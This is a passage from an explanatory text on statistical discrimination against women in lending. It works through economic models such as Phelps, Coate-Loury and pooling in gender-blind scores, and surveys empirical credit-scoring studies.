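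Aigner and Cain give an extreme version, which they credit to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. An employer has perfect information about one group and none about another, though the two are equally able. It therefore rates everyone in the second group as average. If it hires only people it rates above average, it hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

Noisier signals also lower the average quality of the women who are approved. At a cutoff of +0.5, approved women have an average quality of 0.92, compared with 1.06 for approved men, because fewer women have estimates far above the cutoff. If noisier signals were the only difference between the sexes, women who got loans would default more often than men who did. In the lenders' records, women default less often, so noise cannot be the only difference.

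### Do equal averages mean there is no discrimination?

Aigner and Cain denied that unequally reliable signals alone amount to economic discrimination against a group. They defined group discrimination as average pay that is out of proportion to average productivity. In Phelps's model, two equally productive groups receive the same average pay however noisy their signals are. Onuchic explains that this is true in general because estimates that use the available information correctly must average out to the group's true mean. Being in the noisier group hurts people with good signals and helps people with bad signals by the same total amount. According to Aigner and Cain, a law requiring equal pay for equal signals would not improve the group's overall position.

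This argument is persuasive for wages that rise in a straight line with estimated productivity. Onuchic points out that if the relationship is curved, average pay can differ between equally productive groups. The relationship is never a straight line for loans. Approval is all or nothing, which is why the groups in the table pass at different rates. Break-even interest rates also follow a curve, and its direction may be surprising.

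Suppose 90% of women and 90% of men would repay, and the lender borrows at 5%. It cannot tell one woman from another, so it charges all of them 16.7%, the break-even rate for a score of 90%. It can sort the men into two equal halves with scores of 96% and 84%, so it charges them 9.4% and 25%. Men then pay 17.2% on average, slightly more than women. But a woman who would be in the safer half if the lender could sort women the same way pays 16.7% instead of 9.4%.

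If the lender will not charge more than 20%, it refuses the riskier half of the men but lends to every woman. The women pay much more than the men who are approved. Whether noise has hurt women here depends on whether one looks at access to credit or at its price. Aigner and Cain's point about averages does not settle the matter for a safe borrower who pays more because the lender cannot tell that she is safe.

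Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of “Phelpsian” Statistical Discrimination*, show that gaps in average pay between equally skilled groups are impossible only if a group's distribution of skills alone determines what signals employers see. In their model, firms can match workers to different tasks, so pay can depend on estimated skill in many ways. Onuchic calls the result dismal. Whenever employers receive different information about two equally skilled groups, some kind of firm would pay them differently on average, even if neither group's information is better overall.

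### Risk aversion

Aigner and Cain proposed their own way to get a gap in average pay from noise, which is to assume that employers dislike uncertainty. Their employer subtracts a penalty from each estimate in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after seeing the signal:

value to the employer = expected quality − *k* × Var(*q*)(1 − γ)

The constant *k* measures how much the lender dislikes risk. In the example with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the remaining variance is 0.5 for women and 0.2 for men. If *k* is 0.2, the penalty is 0.10 for every woman and 0.04 for every man, so women are worse off by 0.06 on average. A woman with a signal below −0.2 is still rated above a man with the same signal, because the lender gives her bad signal less weight.

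Aigner and Cain doubted that the penalty could be large, for three reasons. Big firms can spread their risks over many workers, and small ones could buy some form of insurance. Employers who mind risk least would compete for the undervalued workers and bid up their wages. A large penalty would also make it profitable to develop better tests for the group whose signals are noisy. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, a gap that seemed to Aigner and Cain too large for risk aversion to explain.

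The argument is even weaker for loans. If a borrower either repays in full or pays nothing, a score of 90% means a 10% chance of losing the money, whether the lender based that score on a detailed file or a sparse one. Greater uncertainty about each woman adds risk only if the lender could be wrong about many women at once. Risk aversion also cannot explain why Coots and colleagues found women's loans more profitable, since the platform rated women as safer on average.

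### Competition for a few places

Noise does the most damage when a decision-maker picks only the very best applicants. In *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, Cornell and Welch (1996) model employers who can judge people from their own background more accurately and who hire the best prospect from a large pool. Everyone in the model knows that the groups are equally able, and no employer prefers its own group, yet the top-rated applicant is still likely to share the employer's background.

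In the last row of the table, about 2 of 1,000 women and 13 of 1,000 men have an estimated quality above +2. An employer with ten openings would fill most of them with men, although just as many women as men have a true quality above +2. Fang and Moro report that as the number of candidates per opening grows, the chance that the better-understood group takes every place approaches one. Cornell and Welch expected this kind of discrimination to be most common and persistent where quality matters greatly but is hard to observe.

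Cornell and Welch's theory rarely fits consumer lending, because a lender with money available can approve everyone who clears its cutoff. It fits better where funds are fixed, as in a small-business programme that can finance ten firms. A scoring model also has no cultural background. But in the theory, understanding a group better means having more signals about each member, and credit files do contain more signals about some people than about others.

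### Are women's credit files noisier?

The best evidence on noise in American credit scores concerns race and income. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million people to test how well mortgage applicants' VantageScores predicted later default. Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity credit over the next two years.

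The score distinguished defaulters from other applicants 7% less accurately among minority applicants than among non-minority applicants, and 9% less accurately among people in the lowest quarter of incomes than among everyone else.

The fault could lie in the model or in the data. If a single model fits minority borrowers badly, giving them a separate one should help. Blattner and Nelson trained several models on about 365,000 applicants and found that separate models for each group barely changed the gap. Giving the groups equal weight in training did not help either.

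Differences in the contents of credit files explained more of the gap in accuracy, roughly half of it. Scores ranked a defaulter below a non-defaulter 72% of the time among people with one or two accounts, compared with 85% among people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a past serious default. Most of the rest of the gap came from people with no recorded default, whose first default was harder to predict if they were poor or belonged to a minority.

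Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of mortgage lending built on Phelps's formula, in which the lender combines a credit score, other information and the group's average. They estimated that the standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In their model, making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half of the approval gap.

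This figure comes from a simulation that holds applicants' true risk constant, but Phelps's theory implies an effect in the same direction. Lenders approved only about 35% of minority applicants, so the cutoff was above the group's average, where noise harms applicants.

Later work disputes part of this account. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model, using credit records from a nationally representative panel of a million households. They too found that the conventional score performed worst for young, low-income and minority borrowers. But their model improved accuracy most for these borrowers, because it handled thin files and past defaults better. It also gave less weight to the length of credit history.

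The two findings can be reconciled by comparing the models' accuracy. Blattner and Nelson's models were about as accurate as the commercial score, and tailoring models of that quality to each group did not help. Albanesi and Vamossy's model was considerably more accurate than the score it replaced. Thin files limit what any model can learn, but the scores in use had apparently not reached that limit.

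Neither study compares women with men, and the credit records that Albanesi and Vamossy used do not include gender. The most direct evidence is Liu and Liang's finding that, among subprime borrowers, scores predicted default slightly better for men than for women. The single women in Li's study had more accounts and longer histories than single men, which should make their scores more accurate, but they also had more past delinquencies, which should make their scores less accurate.

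If women's signals are noisier than men's, the difference is probably much smaller than in the worked example, where the error for women has twice the standard deviation of the error for men. That ratio is close to the one Blattner and Nelson estimated for minority applicants. Even that difference moved approval rates by only five percentage points at a cutoff of +0.5.

### Women and men with equal scores

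A lender that uses gender accurately should pass the calibration test whether the sexes differ in average repayment, in reliability or in both. It scores each applicant at the repayment rate of people of the same sex with the same signal, so women and men with equal scores default equally often. In the example with averages of 90 and 88, a woman with a signal of 85 and a man with a signal of 86.3 both score 87%, because 87% of women with her signal and 87% of men with his repay.

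This holds only if the score is an estimated probability of repayment. Some lenders might instead estimate quality in points, on a scale where each point lost raises the default rate by more than the one before. On such a scale, overrating some applicants and underrating as many others by the same amount raises the average default rate. Blattner and Nelson note that a group with noisier signals will therefore default more often at the same estimate. If women's files are noisier, women should default more than men with the same points.

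In the measured cases, women defaulted less often than men with the same risk rating. At TymeBank, for instance, the difference was about one percentage point within the same risk band. In the American platform's data, the error disappeared once Coots and colleagues' model included gender and race. Phelps's formula implies the same result for a lender with accurate averages.

Accurate statistical discrimination therefore does not explain why these women's scores were too low, because it should have raised the scores of a group that repaid better. A lender with a mistaken average could produce the gap, but the mistake would have to be larger than the gap because the average is only part of the estimate. With a reliability of 0.6, women would default one percentage point less than men with the same score if the lender underestimated women's average by 2.5 points and got men's right.

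## How can a lender's low expectations of a group make themselves true?

Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971, published 1973) describes the self-fulfilling form of statistical discrimination. In lending, it would begin when lenders expect few women to be reliable and refuse those who can't prove they are. Women would then have less reason to become reliable. This process could leave women with fewer loans and a better repayment record than men, but it doesn't explain why women default less often than men with the same score.

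### What the theory needs

Arrow wrote about employers and Black and white workers. Fang and Moro identify three ingredients in the theory:

- Employers can see which group a worker belongs to at no cost.
- Employers have to spend something to find out how productive a worker is.
- Employers already have beliefs about how productive each group's members are.

Lenders can usually tell an applicant's gender from a first name, but the surest way to learn whether someone will repay is to lend them money and wait. Their beliefs about how well a group repays come from past loans or from prejudice.

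In Arrow's model, a firm pays for a test of each worker it considers for a skilled job. Competition drives its profit to zero, so its gain on the workers who pass has to cover the cost of testing everyone:

*r* = π(*v* − *w*), which gives *w* = *v* − *r*/π

Here *r* is the cost of a test, π is the share of the group that has the skill, *v* is what a skilled worker produces and *w* is the wage. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a test costs 20. If 80% of a group has the skill, the firm spends 25 on tests for each skilled worker it finds and pays a wage of 75. If only 40% has the skill, the firm spends 50 on tests for each skilled worker and pays a wage of 50.

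These wages affect who acquires the skill. If unskilled jobs pay 30, the skill is worth 45 to the first group and 20 to the second. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people could learn it at a cost of 45 or less, and 40% for 20 or less. Then 80% of the first group and 40% of the second will learn it, as employers expected, although the groups started out identical.

Fang and Moro found a flaw in this model. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job ends up earning nothing, so he should have taken the unskilled job. If all unskilled workers do that, employers have nobody to screen out.

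### Costs, signals and beliefs

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a version without this problem. Everyone in their model wants the better job, which pays the same to whoever gets it, and employers decide only whom to put in it. Coate and Loury chose this set-up because unequal pay for the same work is a flagrant violation of the law and fairly easy to detect, whereas unequal access to good jobs is harder to see. It also suits loans that a lender offers at a fixed price and can only grant or refuse. In lending terms, the model has four steps:

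1. Each person has a cost of becoming reliable, such as the effort of building up savings or paying every bill on time. These costs have the same distribution among women and men.
2. Each person decides whether to pay that cost, knowing how lenders treat people of their sex.
3. A lender sees the applicant's sex and a signal, but not whether she invested. Better signals are more common among people who did.
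4. The lender approves applicants whose signal meets the standard it has set for their sex.

The lender uses Bayes' rule to combine the signal with its belief about the group. If it believes that a share π of the group has invested, and only investors repay, the chance that an applicant will repay is

π*f*₁ / (π*f*₁ + (1 − π)*f*₀)

where *f*₁ is how common her signal is among investors and *f*₀ is how common it is among everyone else. The same signal implies a better chance of repayment if π is higher. A lender therefore sets an easier standard for a group it thinks well of.

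The applicant compares the cost of investing with the expected gain, which is the value of a loan multiplied by the increase in her chance of approval. The gain is zero if the standard is so high that nobody meets it or so low that everybody does, and it is largest somewhere in between.

An equilibrium is a belief that proves correct once everyone has acted on it. There can be several, because the reward for investing first rises and then falls as the lender's standard gets stricter. Coate and Loury proved that, if signals and costs vary smoothly, there are at least two equilibria with some investment whenever some standard would lead more people to invest than the lender needs to justify setting it. Discrimination occurs when women are in one equilibrium and men in another.

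### Two self-confirming beliefs

An example with three signals, which Coate and Loury also use, makes the trap easier to see. Suppose the cost of becoming reliable is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a loan is worth 1 to every applicant. People who invest always repay and the others always default. The signals are as follows:

| Signal | Investors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 0% |
| Unclear | 60% | 30% |
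| Bad | 0% | 70% |

The lender gains 1 on an investor and loses 2 on anyone else, so it lends only if the chance of repayment is at least two-thirds. It always accepts applicants with good signals and refuses those with bad ones, so it only has to decide whether to lend to those with unclear signals.

If the lender accepts unclear signals, investors are certain to get a loan and others have a 30% chance. Investing is therefore worth 0.7, and the 70% of people whose cost is below that will invest. Out of 100 applicants, 42 investors and 9 others have an unclear signal. The lender is right to accept this group because 42 of the 51, or 82%, will repay.

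If the lender refuses applicants with unclear signals, investors have a 40% chance of a loan and others have none. Investing is then worth only 0.4, so 40% of people invest. Out of every 100 people, 24 investors and 18 others have an unclear signal. The chance of repayment among these 42 is 24/42, or 57%, so the lender is right to refuse them.

The lender accepts unclear signals only if it believes that more than half the group invests. If it initially guesses 45%, it refuses those signals and finds that 40% invest. If it had guessed 55% about the same people, it would have accepted the unclear signals and found that 70% invest. Both outcomes are stable because a slight misjudgement of the investing share does not change the lender's decision.

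The model does not determine which sex ends up facing the strict rule. Fang and Moro note that most theories of this kind aim to explain why inequality persists, without explaining its historical origins. For instance, if lenders once refused women out of dislike, women might still face the strict rule long after the dislike had gone.

### Why one lender cannot break the trap

Lenders also lose from this trap. Per 100 applicants, the lender in the example earns 52 from a group whose applicants it accepts when their signals are unclear, and 16 from a group whose applicants it refuses in that case. After subtracting the cost of investing, the average applicant gains 0.545 under the lenient rule and 0.08 under the strict one.

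Men would lose nothing if women escaped lenders' low expectations, because each group's outcome depends only on how lenders treat that group. Fang and Moro contrast this with a model by Moro and Norman in which firms need workers in both simple and complex jobs, so when more members of one group invest, members of the other have less reason to. The simpler model better fits a consumer lender with enough money to approve everyone who qualifies.

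A lender that understands the trap may still be unable to end it alone. Suppose one lender in twenty starts accepting women with unclear signals, and women cannot choose their lender. Investing is now worth 0.7 at that lender and 0.4 at the other nineteen, or 0.415 on average. Only 41.5% of women invest, so those with unclear signals repay 59% of the time, and the lender that accepts them loses about 0.24 per loan on average. At least a third of lenders would have to change their rule together for these loans to be profitable.

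Coate and Loury concluded that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene, though they found that quotas do not reliably solve the problem. Their argument assumes that workers and employers are matched at random, which is a strong assumption for consumer credit. If women knew which lender accepted unclear signals and could all apply there, investing would be worth 0.7 to them and the lender would profit. Coate and Loury say in a footnote that it would be interesting to study what happens when workers can partly choose their employers.

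However, women would have to hear about the generous lender before deciding whether to invest, and a good payment record takes years to build. A trap seems more likely to last where borrowers know little about lenders' rules or where many lenders rely on the same score.

### Fewer loans and a better repayment record

Now suppose lenders apply the lenient rule to men and the strict rule to women. For every 100 applicants of each sex, the results are:

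| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 70 | 40 |
| Receive a loan | 79 | 16 |
| Repay | 70 | 16 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 89% | 100% |

Fewer women than men are reliable, but every woman who borrows repays, because the lender approves only women with good signals and only women who invested can produce those. The lender also refuses 24 women who invested but whose signals were unclear. Women who borrow can therefore have a better repayment record than men who borrow, even when the lender's low expectations make women in general less reliable.

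As in the American platform's data, lending to women is more profitable in the example. The lender earns 1.00 on each loan to a woman and 0.66 on each loan to a man. Someone who saw only approval rates, repayment rates and returns might easily conclude that the lender demands a higher probability of repayment from women than from men.

The lender does not hold women to a higher standard, because it requires a two-thirds chance of repayment from everyone. Gaebler and Goel's test would also wrongly indicate that it does, since women have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The test requires women's share of applicants to rise steadily or fall steadily with the probability of repayment, and here it does neither. If equal numbers of women and men apply, women are all of the applicants with a 57% chance of repaying, none of those with an 82% chance and 36% of those who are certain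 to repay.

Comparing women and men with the same signal, however, shows either no difference in repayment or, if the lender approves some women with unclear signals as an experiment, worse repayment by women. With an unclear signal, women would repay 57% of the time and men 82%. Without the experiment, the lender's records do not show this gap because no woman with an unclear signal gets a loan. The records allow a comparison only between women and men with good signals, all of whom repay.

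Calibration tests on actual loans mostly found a small difference in women's favour. The trap gives no reason to expect this difference, because a lender that uses gender would accurately score women with unclear signals at 57% and men with unclear signals at 82%.

A gender-blind lender cannot sustain this trap, because it cannot apply different rules to women and men with the same signal. Suppose women and men apply in equal numbers and the lender stops using gender. Of every 93 applicants with unclear signals, 66 (71%) would repay, so the lender accepts them all, including the women. At first, its score overrates the women in this group and underrates the men. Once women learn that the rule has changed, 70% of them invest and the difference between women and men disappears.

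Coate and Loury agree that treating equal test results equally would give both groups the same reason to invest. They set this remedy aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer relied on. Checking is easier when a lender automates its decisions and records the data it used. But ignoring group membership can also reduce investment by the better-off group. If more than two-thirds of the applicants in the example were women, fewer than half of all applicants would have invested, so the lender would refuse everyone with an unclear signal. The share of men who invest would then fall to 40% as well.

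Removing gender also helps less if the model includes close substitutes for it. If lenders had low expectations of part-time workers, for instance, those expectations could become self-fulfilling and affect mostly women.

### When noise discourages investment

Low expectations can also come from poor information. Like Phelps, Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, assumed that employers judge one group less accurately than another, but they let workers choose how much to invest in their skills.

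In their model, as Fang and Moro present it, a worker's productivity is *a* + *bX*, where *a* is natural ability, *X* is the amount invested and *b* is the gain from each unit. The cost of investing is *cX*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Ability has the same distribution in both groups. As in Phelps's model, the employer sees only a noisy signal and pays a wage equal to the worker's expected productivity.

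One more unit of investment raises a worker's signal by *b*, but her wage by only γ*b*, where γ is the signal's reliability. The rest of the estimate depends on the group's average, which one person's effort hardly changes. She invests until the extra wage equals the extra cost, γ*b* = *cX*, which gives

*X* = γ*b*/*c*

If *b* and *c* are both 1, and reliability is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, then men invest 0.8 and women invest 0.5. With perfect information, both would invest 1. On average, women end up 0.3 less productive than men and earn 0.3 less, although their natural ability is the same.

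Aigner and Cain's argument that noise alone leaves equally able groups with equal average pay assumes that productivity is fixed. The argument is weaker if people can change their productivity, because a difference in how well employers can measure the two groups then leads to a real difference in their productivity.

Unlike Arrow's theory, this one starts with groups that differ, and each group has only one outcome. Persuading employers to think better of women would not help for long, because women would still gain less from investing. Employers would need a more accurate way to assess women. In lending, a woman whose savings or bill payments never reach her credit file has less to gain from them in her credit score.

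The theory also fits the repayment data poorly. It predicts that a woman with a good signal will repay less often than a man with the same signal, both because her signal is less reliable and because women on average will have invested less.

### Do expectations change performance?

The clearest field evidence comes from a French grocery chain. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 of its stores. They classified the cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, about 28% of the total, as minority workers. A computer set the cashiers' shifts without considering their preferences, so they worked under different managers on different days more or less by chance.

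The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A manager scores as biased if they match North African names with words for bad workers faster than with words for good ones. Glover and colleagues then checked whether minority cashiers' performance fell more than other cashiers' did under more biased managers.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's bias raised minority cashiers' absence rate by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average rate of 1.6% for all cashiers. With the same increase in bias, those who came to work scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, out of an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They also left earlier, mainly because they were less likely to stay on after their shifts.

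Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well overall. But Glover and colleagues estimated that, under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers a day than majority cashiers. One explanation is that the chain expected less of minority applicants and hired only the stronger ones, whose performance then suffered under biased managers. In the lending example too, the people who pass a stricter standard are better than the group they come from.

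Glover and colleagues infer that biased managers dealt with minority workers less. In a later survey, minority workers were less likely to remember these managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. Hostility does not seem to have been the cause, since minority workers did not report that biased managers disliked them and said these managers gave them less of the unpleasant cleaning work. Only half the workers answered the survey, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

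This experiment supports the idea that low expectations can lower performance, but by a different mechanism from the one in Coate and Loury's model. The same cashier's performance varied from day to day, so her skills cannot explain the change. The finding is also hard to apply to an automated lender, which has no manager for borrowers to respond to. A closer parallel would be a loan officer who neglects clients she expects to default.

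### Evidence from credit

In lending, the evidence is more about who applies than about how borrowers behave. *Bad Credit and Intergroup Differences in Loan Denial Rates* found signs that even lenders who do not discriminate screen out low-risk Black borrowers. This raises denial rates for Black applicants, which confirms earlier beliefs about their poor credit. The racial gap in loan outcomes also explained much of the racial difference in false perceptions of bad credit. The paper describes this as a possible self-fulfilling mechanism.

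Prejudice at some lenders can start a similar process at others. *Self-Selection and Discrimination in Credit Markets* models lenders who combine a signal with their beliefs about their applicants, as Coate and Loury's employers do. An earlier version, *Self-Selection and Discrimination*, explains that when some lenders are bigoted, minority applicants change where or whether they apply. This alters the mix of risks that unprejudiced lenders see and gives them a reason to discriminate statistically.

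These mechanisms can work without anyone becoming less reliable. Suppose half of a group's members have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 75% chance, so the average is 85%. If half of the safer people expect a refusal and don't apply, the average among applicants falls to about 82%. A lender that expects 82% is then right about its applicants but underestimates the group as a whole.

None of this evidence concerns gender or shows whether people who expect a refusal put less effort into becoming reliable. If safer women did not apply, the women who did would tend to be riskier than men with the same signal, unless the signal captured the whole difference. A gender-blind score would then underestimate women's risk, but the American platform's model overestimated it.

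## Why does a model that never sees gender overestimate women's risk?

A gender-blind model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features. That score is the average repayment rate of the women and men who share those features, so it is too low for the women if they repay better than the men. This is nearly the reverse of the statistical discrimination Phelps described, in which a lender judges a woman partly by the average for women. The gender-blind model's error comes from leaving that average out.

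### How pooling lowers women's scores

Estimating one figure for two groups together is called pooling. For borrowers with a given set of features, the blind score is

*s* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

where *w* is the share of these borrowers who are women, *a* is the women's repayment rate and *b* is the men's. The score is therefore too low for women by (1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*) and too high for men by *w*(*a* − *b*).

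Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant's credit file is short or long, and has past loans to 100 women and 100 men.

| Credit file | Women | Women's repayment rate | Men | Men's repayment rate | Blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 92% | 40 | 84% | 88.8% |
| Long | 40 | 95% | 60 | 95% | 95% |

With a cutoff of 90%, the lender refuses everyone with a short file. It approves 40% of women and 60% of men. The women with short files would have passed if the lender had scored them at their own repayment rate of 92%.

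On average, women score 91.3% and repay at 93.2%, while men score 92.5% and repay at 90.6%. The model rates women as riskier than men, although women repay more often. The score is still calibrated overall, so the error shows only when an auditor checks women and men separately.

Women score lower than men in this example because more of them have short files. If half of each sex had short files, women and men would both score 91.5% on average, but women would repay at 93.5% and men at 89.5%. The nearly identical average scores that Experian reported for American women and men are therefore compatible with pooling.

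Whether women have shorter credit histories than men depends on the market. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Equitable AI Challenge* that credit histories put women at a disadvantage because lenders have long excluded them. But the single American women in Li's Federal Reserve study had longer credit histories than the single men.

### More data and different data

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. With 100 million women and 100 million men in the same proportions, the blind score for short files would still be 88.8%. A larger sample makes the lender more certain of this average, but the average combines men and women, so it still understates how often women with short files repay. A more sophisticated model can't help either if file length is its only input.

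A different kind of data, such as rent payments, might correct the error. Suppose that among people with short files, 96% of those who always pay their rent on time repay their loans and 76% of the rest do, whatever their sex. If 80% of these women and 40% of these men always pay their rent on time, 92% of the women and 84% of the men repay, as in the table. A gender-blind model that included rent would then be accurate for both sexes. It would approve 88 of the 100 women and 76 of the 100 men.

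A model given gender but not rent would approve all 100 women and 60 men. It would be calibrated for each sex, but would approve 12 women with a 76% chance of repaying and reject 16 men with a 96% chance. Gender is useful here only as a substitute for information the lender lacks.

Coots and colleagues suggest that the missing information on the American platform might be something like support from family and friends, which helps people keep up payments in a bad month. They stress that this is one of many possible explanations, and that detecting such an error is much easier than finding its cause. A lender might not be able to identify the missing factors, let alone collect data on them.

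### Leaving out the group average

In the earlier example of Phelps's theory, the lender estimated 87.0% for a woman with a signal of 85 and 86.2% for a man with the same signal, because women repaid better on average. A gender-blind lender gives both the same estimate, which is 86.6% if women and men with that signal are equally common. The woman's estimate is now 0.4 points too low, and she falls below a cutoff of 87%.

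A gender-blind lender overestimates women's risk because it can't take into account that women repay better than men with the same signal. If it used gender to correct the error, it would be practising the accurate statistical discrimination that Phelps described, which in this case would benefit women.

Pooling can also favor women. If women with some set of features repaid worse than men with the same features, a blind score would be too high for them. Coots and colleagues found that, on the same platform, the reconstructed model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. They also note that risk assessments in criminal justice tend to overestimate how likely women are to reoffend.

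### What happens when lenders leave gender out?

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied 79,386 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. About 1.3% of the women and 1.8% of the men missed two monthly payments in a row, which the bank counted as default. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard scoring method that gives each feature a fixed weight, and found that women's odds of default were 37% lower than those of men with the same other features.

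Leaving gender out hardly changed the model's accuracy. Its AUC, which measures how often the model rates a defaulter as riskier than a repayer, was 0.890 with and without gender.

But the choice of model did affect who would get a loan. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried customers, because in married couples the husband often applies for both. If the bank had rejected 60% of them, the results would have been as follows:

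| Model | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without gender | 54% | 65% |
| With gender | 45% | 71% |

The choice would have decided the outcome for about one unmarried woman in eleven.

These loans are old, and the simulation covers only people the bank had accepted. In a 2019 summary from the University of Edinburgh Business School, Andreeva herself warned against extending the findings to all groups and credit products.

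*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) found a similar pattern in more recent data from Lithuania, covering 9,707 loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. Men's odds of default were 37% higher than those of women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan size. If a woman had a 6% chance of defaulting, a similar man would have had a chance of about 8%. Yet gender made no significant difference to the interest rates the platform charged. Women also defaulted less than men in almost every interest-rate bracket, a comparison that is close to a calibration test.

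A model that never sees gender can still be accurate for both sexes if its other features account for the difference between them, as the rent example shows. The Lithuanian study therefore goes too far in concluding that any pricing model without gender will necessarily pool borrowers with different risks and misprice them. The Lithuanian platform's features apparently did not account for the difference, and neither did those of the American platform, whose error disappeared when Coots and colleagues added gender and race.

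### Can other features stand in for gender?

A model without gender still picks up some of its effect through correlated features. In the car-loan data, these included occupation, income and marital status. When Andreeva and Matuszyk dropped gender from the model, the estimated reduction in the odds of default for working in a mostly female occupation rose from 40% to 46%, because occupation now captured part of the effect of being a woman.

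If women are safer borrowers than their scores suggest, a proxy for gender raises their scores. A set of proxies that identified every woman correctly would remove the error from pooling them with men. People often worry that proxies let a model that never sees gender discriminate covertly against women, which can happen if women are the riskier group.

Real proxies are much weaker than that. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tried to predict the gender of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers from the rest of their data. Their best AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Age and marital status were the most useful demographic clues, and credit limits and recent bills also helped somewhat. This result shows that a blind model cannot recover most of what it would need to score women accurately. Navya and colleagues focus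 instead on the gender information that does leak through, which they treat as proof that blindness fails.

Such a proxy helps little in the short-file example. Suppose 65% of women and 35% of men have a certain kind of job, so that the job predicts gender with an AUC of 0.65, and the job has no other connection with repayment. Among people with short files, 39 women and 14 men have this job, and their blind score rises to 89.9%. The score of the other 21 women and 26 men falls to 87.6%. On average, women with short files are now underrated by 2.9 points instead of 3.2, and all of them are still below the cutoff.

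The proxy also increases the error for the 21 women without the typical job, whose scores were already too low. A proxy can therefore reduce the error for women as a group while increasing it for women who don't fit the pattern.

Removing the proxies as well makes the model less accurate. When Andreeva and Matuszyk dropped occupation, income and marital status along with gender, the AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.881, a statistically significant decrease. These features predict default for reasons besides their correlation with gender, and without them the model groups together people who differ even more.

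### How training can add to the error

The pooling formula describes a model that correctly estimates the average for each set of features. In practice, someone also has to choose the features and settings, and those choices can depend on whether gender is available.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon's *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022) used a large public data set from a global online lender to simulate three kinds of rule: lenders may collect gender and use it, may collect it but not put it in the model, or may not collect it at all. Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

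In the simpler models, the discrimination came from leaving out gender, as with the car loans. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to changes in training, including which features were constructed and selected once gender was removed.

In the car-loan data, having three or more children tripled a woman's estimated odds of default, compared with having none, but had no statistically significant effect among men. It was also insignificant in the gender-blind model, where men made up 73% of the sample. A builder who kept only significant features would have dropped this one and lost information relevant to women's risk.

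Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing the training data to represent women and men equally reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. The pooling formula may explain why. If women are 27% of the borrowers with some set of features and repay 8 points better than the men, their score is 5.8 points too low. Giving both sexes equal weight cuts this to 4 points. But it also raises the men's overestimate from 2.2 points to 4, so the lender expects more repayment overall than it gets. Estimating each applicant's gender and using the estimate worked better in the simulations, with almost no loss of accuracy and slightly more profit.

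### Adding gender or building separate models

A lender that is allowed to use gender can add it to a single model or train separate models for women and men, which Caire and Fernandez Vidal treat as distinct options in their guide for lenders. AB Bank Zambia used a simple version of the first option, giving every woman the same number of extra points.

A flat bonus of this kind can be right for women on average but wrong for most individual women. The table compares three models on the earlier short-file example. The flat bonus is the one that best fits the past loans, and it puts each woman 4 points above a man with the same file.

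| Group | Repayment rate | Blind score | With flat bonus | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, short file | 92% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 92% |
| Women, long file | 95% | 95% | 97.4% | 95% |
| Men, short file | 84% | 88.8% | 86.4% | 84% |
| Men, long file | 95% | 95% | 93.4% | 95% |

With the bonus, women's predicted repayment averages 93.2%, which matches their actual repayment. But women with short files are still underrated, and women with long files are now overrated, because the bonus doesn't depend on file length and the sexes differ only when files are short.

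The economist Sean Higgins, one of Chioda's co-authors, compared the problem to predicting deaths when he explained it to the Financial Alliance for Women in *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*. Around age 20, mortality rises much more for men than for women. A model without gender misses this difference, and so does one that subtracts the same amount from women's predicted mortality at every age. The model has to let the effect of age differ between women and men.

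In the car-loan models, being single rather than married multiplied the estimated odds of default by 5.4 among men and 2.3 among women. The gender-blind model used a factor of 4.3 for everyone, much closer to the men's figure because most borrowers were men.

More flexible methods can in principle find these patterns automatically. XGBoost, which Coots and colleagues used, can split borrowers by gender and then by file length. It takes data to determine whether separate models still improve on it.

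### The Dominican and Mexican studies

Some of the first results came from the Dominican Republic in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women*, Higgins and his colleagues had data on 20,000 low-income people, half of them women. They trained one model on everyone, with gender included, and another on the women alone. In preliminary results, 93% of the women qualified for more credit under the women-only model. Higgins later told the Financial Alliance for Women that scores rose for about 80% of women, which was also a preliminary figure.

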